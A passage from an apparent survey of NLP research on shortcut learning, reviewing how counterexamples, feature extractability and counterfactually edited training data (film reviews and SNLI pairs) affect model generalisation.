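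The difficulty of the strong feature mattered a great deal. For the repeated prefix and the matching ends, weak-only examples helped on strong-only cases, but less than a third as much as on weak-only cases. For equal neighbours, the hardest feature, they didn't help on strong-only cases at all.

To see which feature the models were using, Jha and colleagues computed the mutual information between each feature and the prediction. It is close to 1 bit when the feature decides the answer and close to 0 when it has no influence. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, the models used it and ignored the 2 even with 10,000 "both" examples for every weak-only one. When the strong feature was equal neighbours, models trained on one weak-only example for every "both" example stopped relying on the 2. But their predictions depended on the strong feature far less than they should have, unless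 the models had also seen very many strong-only examples.

### Two phases

Accuracy on the four types of case shows roughly which rule a model is following. This table gives the pattern that each of five simple rules would produce:

| Rule | Both (label 1) | Neither (label 0) | Weak-only (label 0) | Strong-only (label 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
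| Always answer 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Always answer 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Answer 1 if there is a 2 and the strong feature holds | right | right | right | wrong |
| Answer 1 if the strong feature holds | right | right | right | right |

Without counterexamples, the models follow the top rule. As the number of strong-only examples rises to about 2,000, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rises on strong-only and "both" cases and stays flat or falls on weak-only and "neither" cases. The models are moving towards always answering 1. They are changing their answers for sequences without a 2, but still not using the strong feature. Jha and colleagues checked this by measuring how much more often a model answered 1 on "both" cases than on weak-only ones. All of these sequences contain a 2, so only a model that detects the strong feature can tell them apart, and in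 this phase the gap did not grow.

Beyond about 1%, all four accuracies rise together. No rule based only on the 2 can produce this, so the models have begun to use the strong feature.

Jha and colleagues suggest that in the early phase the models find some other pattern that works in training and fails on the test sequences, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers. On sequences made of unfamiliar numbers, this new shortcut would look like a change of default answer. The models can't actually have switched to always answering 1, since that rule would misclassify the 100,000 "neither" sequences in the training set.

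Adding weak-only examples produces roughly the mirror image, with noisier curves. The models move towards answering 0 when the input contains a 2, so accuracy on "both" cases falls (a coefficient of −0.44). Min and colleagues saw the same effect on a real task, where their swapped sentences lowered accuracy on entailed overlap pairs. With more weak-only examples, the models recover, but on the two hardest features they never reach high accuracy on strong-only cases. They reach perfect accuracy on the other three types, which matches the fourth rule in the table, where the strong feature counts only if there is also a 2.

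The fourth rule is reasonable to learn from such data. If the training set has no strong-only examples, "equal neighbours" and "equal neighbours and a 2" fit the data equally well, and nothing in the loss favours the simpler rule. For equal neighbours, when the training set had 0 or 10 strong-only examples, adding weak-only examples made no difference to performance on strong-only cases, however many were added. When strong-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding weak-only examples could make that performance worse.

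This result is less discouraging for NLI than it looks. McCoy and colleagues count only about 2,400 MNLI pairs with complete word overlap, while about a third of the 392,702 pairs are entailments. Nearly all MNLI entailments therefore lack complete overlap, which makes them strong-only examples for that shortcut. MNLI lacks weak-only examples, which templates supply. Tasks in which the shortcut accompanies nearly every positive example are closer to the bad case.

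Jha and colleagues also warn that testing only on the targeted cases exaggerates the benefit. This criticism partly applies to HANS, whose pairs all have complete overlap, so it tests only the "both" and weak-only cases.

The setup is simpler than real data, which has many shortcuts at once and an intended rule that is rarely a single feature. Since the initial training set always had 200,000 sequences, the experiment can't show whether the turning point is a fixed number of examples (about 2,000) or a fixed share of the data (about 1%). Jha and colleagues also left open whether large pretrained models behave the same way.

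### Extractability in pretrained models

Most of the same team took up that last question in a follow-up, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). They started from the puzzle behind the missed connection hypothesis, that BERT fails on HANS although a classifier can recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy. They proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on the evidence in the fine-tuning data and the feature's relative extractability. They measured evidence as the share of weak-only examples, and relative extractability as the MDL of the shortcut divided by the MDL of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

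They first repeated the number task with only weak-only counterexamples. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the training data (200 sequences) was enough to remove all errors, including those on strong-only cases. When the strong feature was matching ends, the models still failed on strong-only cases even when weak-only examples made up a large share of the training data. This time the MDL was about 398,000 bits for matching ends and 242,000 for equal neighbours, the reverse of their order in the earlier paper. MDL differs by a factor of hundreds between easy and hard features, but it seems too unstable to rank the hard ones.

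The main experiment trained models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, using sentences generated from grammars. The intended features were three rules of syntax, and the shortcuts were things like sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. For example, "ever" needs a negative context, so "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. The shortcut is to look for a negation anywhere in the sentence, which fails on "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" because the negation is in the wrong place.

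This gave 20 pairs, each with an intended feature and a shortcut. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and an LSTM with pretrained word vectors on about 2,000 sentences, of which 0% to 50% were weak-only. They recorded the smallest weak-only share at which each model's F-score exceeded 0.99.

The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share of counterexamples required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even without counterexamples in the training data. For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the shortcut alone predicted the required share almost as well (−0.73), so the difficulty of the intended feature added little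 to the prediction.

The test sets had no strong-only cases, which are hard to generate in English, so a model that followed the fourth rule in the table above would pass. The correlations therefore show how many counterexamples it takes to stop a model from using a shortcut, but not whether the model then applies the intended rule in every case.

Lovering and colleagues also point out that a correlation does not show that extractability causes the difference. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) manipulated extractability in models trained on synthetic languages. The unwanted feature was the language of the text, because a model that keeps its languages separate can't use in one what it learned in the other. When each word is one token and the languages share no vocabulary, almost any token identifies the language, but when each character is one token, the model has to combine many tokens to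 identify it. At the same percentage of parallel data (the same content in both languages), the character-level models transferred knowledge between languages better. Writing one language in capitals made the languages easy to distinguish again and removed some of the benefit.

Pretraining can also change what a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted a linguistic rule and a surface pattern equally well. The models learned to represent the linguistic features early in pretraining, but preferred them over surface features only after pretraining on far more text. This result fits the missed connection hypothesis.

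### Learning from a few natural counterexamples

MNLI already contains some weak-only counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models succeed on HANS because of these examples. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, so the two papers probably matched words differently. Both counts are about 0.2% of the data or less.

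Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, as badly as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not hurt their scores. They concluded that pretraining makes a model much better at learning from a handful of examples but does not enable it to extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

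The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a challenge set for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The shortcut in PAWS is to assume that two questions with the same words mean the same thing, which fails on "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The usual training set for the task, a collection of question pairs from Quora, has 247 counterexamples. Yet no pretrained model reached 43% on PAWS, and a BERT without pretraining did about as well as the pretrained models.

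When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS, even with all 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex syntax. The difference between the two sets resembles the gap between detecting a 1 and detecting equal neighbours, although Tu and colleagues did not measure MDL.

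Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, the usual stopping point, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Training for longer gave 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original HANS paper. Stopping when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off will therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much counterexamples can help.

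Training on several related datasets at once also helped. It raised BERT from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS, while RoBERTa improved only on PAWS. The gain on PAWS depended on the few counterexamples in the Quora data. Removing 228 of them lowered BERT's score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%.

Researchers can get more out of such examples without knowing the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for training examples that a model learns and later forgets, or never learns, and found that these overlap with the counterexamples. Fine-tuning the model again on only the forgettable examples substantially improved results on challenge sets for three tasks.

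### Later tests, on larger models

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design of Lovering and colleagues with GPT-2 and reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for its output instead of a correct label. GPT-2 had to continue a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively otherwise. Harder features again needed more evidence. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, weak-only prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model did well on them.

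Cruz and colleagues did test strong-only prompts, and more evidence clearly helped on these in only one task. In the hardest task, a high share of weak-only examples made the model fail on prompts with both features. They suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, which is the "always answer 0" rule.

Larger models do not reliably avoid shortcuts. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters was less robust than the 7-billion version to a shortcut based on writing style. Llama 3 8B resisted some shortcuts better than Llama 2 7B and others worse, perhaps because a stronger model also picks up subtler cues.

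Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted cue. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in some arithmetic settings it stayed level or rose. The evidence that larger models are more robust was inconclusive. In many of these datasets, the cue appeared only in correct answers, even at the 10% level. Lowering the share therefore added no weak-only counterexamples, so the study doesn't test how many a large model needs.

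Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect", and so did 5% of the correct ones. About one example in twenty was therefore a counterexample, either a correct solution with the sentence or an incorrect one without it.

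The score is the chance that a model rates a correct solution above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models averaged 0.96 when the stated opinion had the same link to correctness as in training and 0.08 when that link was reversed, so they were mostly following the opinion. Training on balanced data, where the opinion did not predict correctness, raised the score on the reversed test to 0.79.

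The same models also learned to tell lawyers from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. They scored 0.38 on the reversed test after skewed training and 0.95 after balanced training. At the same share of counterexamples, they did better on this task than on the maths problems, probably because it is easier to tell someone's occupation from a biography than to tell whether a proof is correct from its steps. The models also scored 0.76 on the reversed biographies before any fine-tuning, but only 0.11 on the reversed maths problems. They already deferred to the stated opinion in the maths problems, so the skewed data could change little there.

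## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by hand

Min et al. and Jha et al. each built examples to counter a shortcut they already knew about. Kaushik et al. wanted a method that does not require identifying the shortcut first. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied, and told them to change nothing else. Rewrites that follow this instruction balance every irrelevant feature across the labels, including features that nobody has noticed. Later researchers have reused both edited datasets many times.

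### How the workers rewrote the texts

The workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to live in the United States, have completed at least 500 tasks and have an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 workers, 518 wrote edits that reached the final datasets. Each worker saw a text and its new label, and was asked to make a small number of changes that kept the text coherent and made the label accurate, without changing any part unnecessarily.

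Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest 20% of the film reviews and drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half positive and half negative. Two workers rewrote each review to reverse its verdict. Over four weeks, the researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%, which were spam or still had the old verdict. They dropped the 60 reviews that had no acceptable rewrite and kept one rewrite, chosen at random, for each of the other 2,440. They used 1,707 of these pairs for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488 for testing.

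Workers found many ways to reverse a review's verdict. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others kept the words of praise but undercut them. One changed a "fantastic" underground world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic", and another put scare quotes around "deep" and "realistic" and added "who are they kidding?".

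Two workers given the same review often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions that both workers had edited by the number that either had. It averaged 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest ones. The instruction to make no unnecessary changes therefore doesn't identify a single set of words that makes a review positive or negative, because different edits can change the verdict of a long review.

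SNLI has three labels, so each sentence pair needed more edits. Workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, keeping the premise fixed, and then rewrote the premise twice, keeping the hypothesis fixed. For example, one premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank, and the hypothesis that she is doing so "while camping" is neutral. Deleting "while camping" changed the label to entailment. In another pair, the hypothesis mentions an elderly woman in a crowd, and replacing "woman" with "person" in the premise changed the label from entailment to neutral.

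Three other workers checked the label of each edited pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an original pair only if all four of its edits were valid, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

Workers earned $0.65 for each rewrite and $0.15 for each check. In pilot runs a review took about five minutes, so the pay came to $7.80 an hour, a little above the federal minimum wage. The study cost $10,778.14, or slightly less than a dollar for each of the roughly 11,500 edited texts in the two datasets, which is cheap for a research dataset but expensive for a routine training step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a language model nearly the same instruction, to edit the premise minimally and leave the hypothesis alone.

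### Results on the film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) and a naive Bayes model both work from word counts. A Bi-LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, started without any pretraining. The other two were an LSTM on top of ELMo, a pretrained network from 2018, and BERT. This table gives the accuracy of three of them, in percent, on the 488 original test reviews and on their rewrites:

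| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals (equal-size baseline) | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
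| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewrites | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

A Bi-LSTM trained only on original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of their rewrites, not far above guessing. Training only on rewrites gave the opposite pattern. Training on both gave 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. Extra data can't explain the gain on rewrites, because training on 3,400 originals raised accuracy there only to 59.6%, and training on 19,000 raised it only to 68.0%.

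Compared with the equal-size baseline, training with the edits lowered accuracy on the original test set by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, but raised it by 1.1 to 3.7 points for the other three models. The test set has 488 reviews, so 1.7 points is about eight reviews, and even BERT's loss may be due to chance.

Scores on the rewritten test reviews probably make the models look better than they are. The same pool of workers wrote the training rewrites and the test rewrites, so a model can score higher by learning their habits, such as replacing "bad" and "worst" with "great" and "best". All five models scored higher when trained and tested on rewrites than when trained and tested on originals, though ELMo did so by only 0.1 points. Kaushik and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to recognise rewrites and apply separate rules to them. BERT could tell rewrites from originals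 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The out-of-distribution tests are better evidence, because no worker had edited those texts. The Amazon reviews covered beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software, where a film's genre is no help. The comparison is again between the combined set and the same number of originals:

| Test data | Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | ELMo | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
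|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Originals and rewrites | 77.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Amazon | Originals only | 74.7 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | Originals and rewrites | 66.5 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 82.9 |
| Twitter | Originals only | 61.2 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 55.3 | 79.3 |
| Yelp | Originals and rewrites | 87.6 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 89.4 |
| Yelp | Originals only | 81.8 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

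The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

Some of the largest gains depended on the test sets having unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which raises the score of a model that happens to favour the more common label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison on balanced test sets, without ELMo. The edits helped in all 12 cases. On Amazon, the gain shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3 for naive Bayes and from 5.1 to 3.3 for BERT, but BERT's gain on Twitter grew from 3.6 points to 10.2.

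Kaushik and colleagues also measured how well models could learn sentiment from the unedited words. They deleted every edited span from the original training reviews, which left text that fits either verdict, and tested the resulting models on intact reviews. The SVM got 57.8% right, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, while BERT and ELMo were at chance. When trained on the full reviews, the simpler models also gave large weights to words such as "will", "my" and "has" (positive) and "script", "minutes" and "effort" (negative). These weights, like those on the genre words, disappeared after training on the combined set. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to workers never editing such words, which is nearly right, but "even" is on the list of irrelevant words and is also among the ten words that workers most often inserted and removed.

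Results were more mixed with a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, which *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned on the same reviews. Adding the human rewrites raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 88.7% on single sentences from film reviews and from 73.0% to 80.7% on tweets, but lowered it from 94.9% to 92.2% on Yelp and from 95.2% to 94.3% on food reviews. Adding copies of each review with a few words randomly replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped, and the label unchanged, was far cheaper and did better on all four. Such copies leave a genre shortcut about as strong as before, as in the arithmetic with "horror", so they probably didn't help RoBERTa-large by removing shortcuts. Part of the human rewrites' effect may also come from having more, or noisier, training examples.

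### Results on the sentence pairs

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and tested it on 400 original SNLI pairs, on pairs with a rewritten premise and on pairs with a rewritten hypothesis:

| Training pairs | Original | Rewritten premise | Rewritten hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,664 edited pairs | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both (8,330) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
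| 8,300 originals (equal-size baseline) | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Compared with the equal-size baseline, training with the edited pairs raised scores by 20 points on rewritten premises and 3.5 on rewritten hypotheses, but lowered them by 4.3 points on ordinary SNLI pairs, a larger drop than for the reviews. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs, 60 times as much data, did better than BERT trained with the edits on rewritten hypotheses but was still 10 points behind on rewritten premises.

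Pairs with rewritten premises are hard to label because the label always changes while the hypothesis stays the same, so any clue in the hypothesis that pointed to the old label now points to a wrong one. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypotheses and trained on all of SNLI correctly labeled 69.0% of ordinary pairs but 15.4% of pairs with rewritten premises, less than half the accuracy of random guessing.

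The same blind model shows whether the edits remove these clues. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 69.0% to 44.0% when it was trained on the 8,330 originals and edits. Part of that drop comes from the much smaller training set, since the model got 60.2% when trained on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses. The edits themselves account for the other 16 points or so of the 25-point drop. Some clues remain, because always choosing the most common label gives only 34.7%.

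The design explains both the fall and what is left. Each original contributes five training pairs. Three share the original hypothesis but have different premises and labels, so the hypothesis alone gives no information about their labels. The other two have new hypotheses, each of which occurs with only one label, and workers left clues in these. "No" is among the words they most often inserted when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction, and it is one of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found in the original SNLI.

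Every NLI test in the study used SNLI pairs or edits of them, so there was no out-of-distribution NLI test to match the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results. Later researchers who ran such tests got less favourable results. When Bae and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the original pairs, it scored 73.3% and 74.0% on two sets of MNLI examples. Adding the human edits lowered the scores to 71.7% and 71.5%. Both sets contain only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, where the loss of hypothesis clues ought to help most. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the edited pairs to other languages and uses them as an out-of-distribution test.

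### Two causal readings

The first study showed that the edits helped on other kinds of text but did not explain why. In the follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues worked out an explanation for a much simpler case, a linear regression with two features. Suppose the opinion a review expresses is a number x₁, its genre vocabulary is a number x₂, and its verdict is a number y. A hidden variable z, such as the kind of film, affects both the opinion and the vocabulary.

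In the causal reading, the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and marks it positive or negative:

x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u_y

The constants a, b and c are the strengths of the three influences, and each u is independent random variation. Let s_z, s₁ and s₂ be the variances of z, u₁ and u₂. The vocabulary x₂ correlates with the verdict because z links them, but it has no effect on the verdict. With enough data, a regression of y on both features gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero, because x₂ adds no information about y once x₁ is included.

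Now suppose the regression sees x₁ only with a random error of variance s_e. The two weights become

w₁ = aD / (D + E)

w₂ = abc·s_e·s_z / (D + E)

where D = s_z(b²s₂ + c²s₁) + s₁s₂ and E = s_e(c²s_z + s₂). As the error grows, E grows, so the weight on opinion shrinks and the weight on genre vocabulary rises. A blurred view of the opinion leaves some uncertainty about it. The genre words reduce that uncertainty, because they are evidence about z and therefore about x₁. With every constant and variance set to 1, the weights are:

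| What the regression sees | Weight on opinion (x₁) | Weight on genre (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Error of variance 1 in x₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Error of variance 3 in x₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited error in x₁ | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Error of variance 1 in x₁ and 3 in x₂ | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Error of variance 1 in x₁, with rewritten copies added | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In the last row, each review has a rewritten copy with the opposite opinion, −x₁, and the same genre vocabulary, x₂. In the combined data, genre no longer correlates with opinion or with the verdict, so it gets no weight, no matter how blurred x₁ is. In causal-graph terms, the editor has intervened on x₁ and cut its link to z.

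With the same numbers, the regression that uses genre has an expected squared error of 1.60 on data like the original, and the one trained with rewritten copies has 1.67. If the new data have no link between z and the genre words (c = 0), the first regression's error rises to 1.72, and if the link reverses (c = −1), it rises to 1.92. The second regression's error stays at 1.67 in both cases. BERT's film-review results follow the same pattern, slightly worse on the original reviews and better on other kinds of text.

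"Error" needs an interpretation here, since the words of a review are not misread at random. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples has an imperfect internal representation of opinion, which has much the same effect as random misreading. The size of the drops fits this argument. The SVM, which counts words, lost 29 points when it moved from originals to rewrites, while BERT, which should represent opinion better because of its pretraining, lost 5.

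In the anticausal reading, the writer's verdict produces the words. A regression that predicts the verdict then uses the genre words even when there is no error, because the opinion words are only an imperfect sign of what the writer thinks. With all constants at 1, the weights are 0.63 on the opinion words and 0.13 on the genre words. Rewriting becomes an intervention on the label, in which the worker simulates the review that would have existed if only the verdict had been different. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adopts this reading on the grounds that it fits how most NLI and sentiment data are produced. The reading does fit SNLI, whose workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to match.

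Both readings imply that the edits should remove the weight on genre, so the film-review results can't distinguish between them. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative and acknowledge a gap between it and real text. The algebra assumes a perfect editor, who changes x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. It also assumes that a review has one "opinion" feature, which is hard to reconcile with two workers agreeing on only a quarter of their edits.

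### Replacing words with noise

The analogy does lead to a test. If the words that workers edited play the part of x₁, then replacing them with random words in the training data should push a model towards the remaining words, and it should do worse on other kinds of text than on film reviews. Replacing the unedited words should make the model rely more on the edited ones. It should then hold up better on other kinds of text, and perhaps improve. Kaushik and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of either the edited or the unedited words in the 1,707 original reviews, trained classifiers on the result, and repeated each run five times. These are the accuracies without noise and with every word of one kind replaced:

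| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM | Edited | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | Unedited | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | Unedited | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaved as expected from the analysis. Noise in the edited words lowered its accuracy by 11 points on film reviews and 28 on Yelp, while noise in the unedited words lowered it by 10 points on film reviews and raised it on all three other sources. With all the edited words replaced, the SVM scored 76.7% on original film reviews but only 17.1% on the rewrites. A model that has learned to predict the verdict from the unedited words gets the rewrites wrong, because they have the same unedited words and the opposite verdict.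 The 76.7% is much higher than the 57.8% that the SVM scored when the first study deleted the edited spans, so the estimate of how well the unedited words predict the verdict depends heavily on the set-up.

BERT's results only partly match the prediction. Noise in the edited words lowered its accuracy more on every other source than on film reviews. But noise in all the unedited words also lowered its accuracy everywhere, and by more on Twitter (17.7 points) than on film reviews (16.1). Only light noise helped, and not on every source. Replacing 10% to 30% of the unedited words added one to three points on Amazon and Yelp, and nothing on Twitter. Unedited words make up most of a review, so replacing all of them leaves little fluent text for a model that depends on it.

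A second set of film reviews, in which annotators highlighted the words that justified the verdict instead of rewriting the text, gave similar results. Longformer, a model built for long documents, lost 14.0 points on film reviews and 26.4 on Yelp when random words replaced the highlighted ones. When random words replaced the other words instead, it lost 17.3 points on film reviews and only 3.9 on Yelp.

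The evidence from NLI is weaker. The researchers trained BERT to separate entailments from contradictions in SNLI, again with highlighted words, and used MNLI as one of the out-of-distribution tests. They first used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Noise in those words lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on SNLI and 22 to 25 on MNLI, while noise in the other words lowered it by 6.2 points on SNLI and about 5 on MNLI. But most of the words in these pairs were highlighted, so adding noise to the same percentage of each kind affected far more highlighted words. The researchers then repeated the test on pairs with roughly equal numbers of both kinds. Noise in the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 20.3 points on SNLI and by 19.5 and 21.7 on the two MNLI sets, so it was mostly no more harmful on the new source. Noise in the other words lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on SNLI and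 by 12.2 and 15.0 on MNLI.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could replace people in finding the important words. They tried two common methods. One chose the words with the largest attention weights, which a Bi-LSTM uses to combine the words into a single representation. The other chose the words with the highest saliency, a measure of how strongly a small change in a word affects the model's output. Neither reproduced the pattern seen with words chosen by people. When random words replaced those that the attention method marked as important, BERT's accuracy was 90.3% on film reviews and 79.3% on Amazon, higher than without noise. When random words replaced those marked as unimportant, its accuracy fell to 67.2% and 52.6%.

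The tests on reviews therefore suggest that the words people edit or highlight carry a signal that transfers to new kinds of text better than the signal in the other words. We would expect this if those words correspond to x₁, but also if people simply choose the most common and explicit words of praise and blame, which appear in reviews of everything. The tests can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that shortcuts were the main reason the original models did worse on other kinds of text.

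### Rewriting by machine

Collecting edits by hand is slow, so Kaushik and colleagues compared hand edits with automatic rewriting. They used four style transfer methods, published between 2017 and 2020, designed to change the sentiment of a sentence while keeping its content. Each method converted the 1,707 reviews one sentence at a time, and the researchers trained the classifiers on the originals plus the converted reviews.

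Every classifier scored higher on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp with the human rewrites than with rewrites from any of the four automatic methods. BERT, for example, scored 83.3% on Amazon with the human rewrites, 80.0% with the same number of originals, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the automatic rewrites. In the paper's results, the automatic rewrites beat an equal number of originals in 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on Twitter and none on Amazon, although the paper describes them as often better.

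The paper takes this as a hint that human feedback has special value, but the automatic rewrites were poor examples. A naive Bayes classifier trained only on one method's output got 37.8% of the original reviews right, well below chance. Many of those rewrites evidently failed to reverse the verdict, so they entered the training set with the wrong label. The comparison shows that label-flipping copies have to be accurate, but not whether a person has to write them. More recent work with much better generators supports this. *Macro* (2026) added language-model edits to the training data of a classifier for two multilingual datasets. Edits from its proposed method improved accuracy on both, while edits from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

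## Edited examples against the same number of new ones

Adding edited examples to a training set gives the model examples that work against its shortcuts, but it also makes the training set larger. Kaushik and colleagues separated the two effects with an equal-size baseline, but they had no out-of-distribution test for NLI and did not ask whether the money spent on edits would have been better spent on new examples. Two papers took up these questions. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) kept the number of examples equal. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) kept the budget equal, so the number of examples depended on the price of an edit. The results of the two papers mostly agree, although their titles suggest otherwise, and they disagree mainly about that price.

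### The same number of sentence pairs

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on three training sets. The first, built by Kaushik and colleagues, had 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 SNLI seeds and their edits. The second had 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the third had only the 1,700 seeds. They drew the ordinary set five times, trained 20 models in each round with different learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds, and compared the median scores.

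Huang and colleagues tested out-of-distribution generalisation on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs. Models trained on the seeds and edits did better than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Without the comparison to ordinary pairs, the edits would have appeared to improve generalisation.

Some later work doesn't compare edited examples with the same number of new ones. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares a BERT trained on 500 examples and their machine-made edits with a BERT trained on only the 500 examples, so any gain could come from the extra data alone. *CORE* (2022), which also tests machine-made edits, includes a baseline with the same number of extra examples from the original source.

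MNLI may be a weak test of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because it shares many of SNLI's cues and a model that stopped using them could lose points. Huang and colleagues also tested on challenge examples, where these cues don't help, and the edits again gave no general advantage. Models trained on edited and ordinary pairs scored similarly in most categories, including antonyms, numerical reasoning, spelling errors and several kinds of logical and lexical inference.

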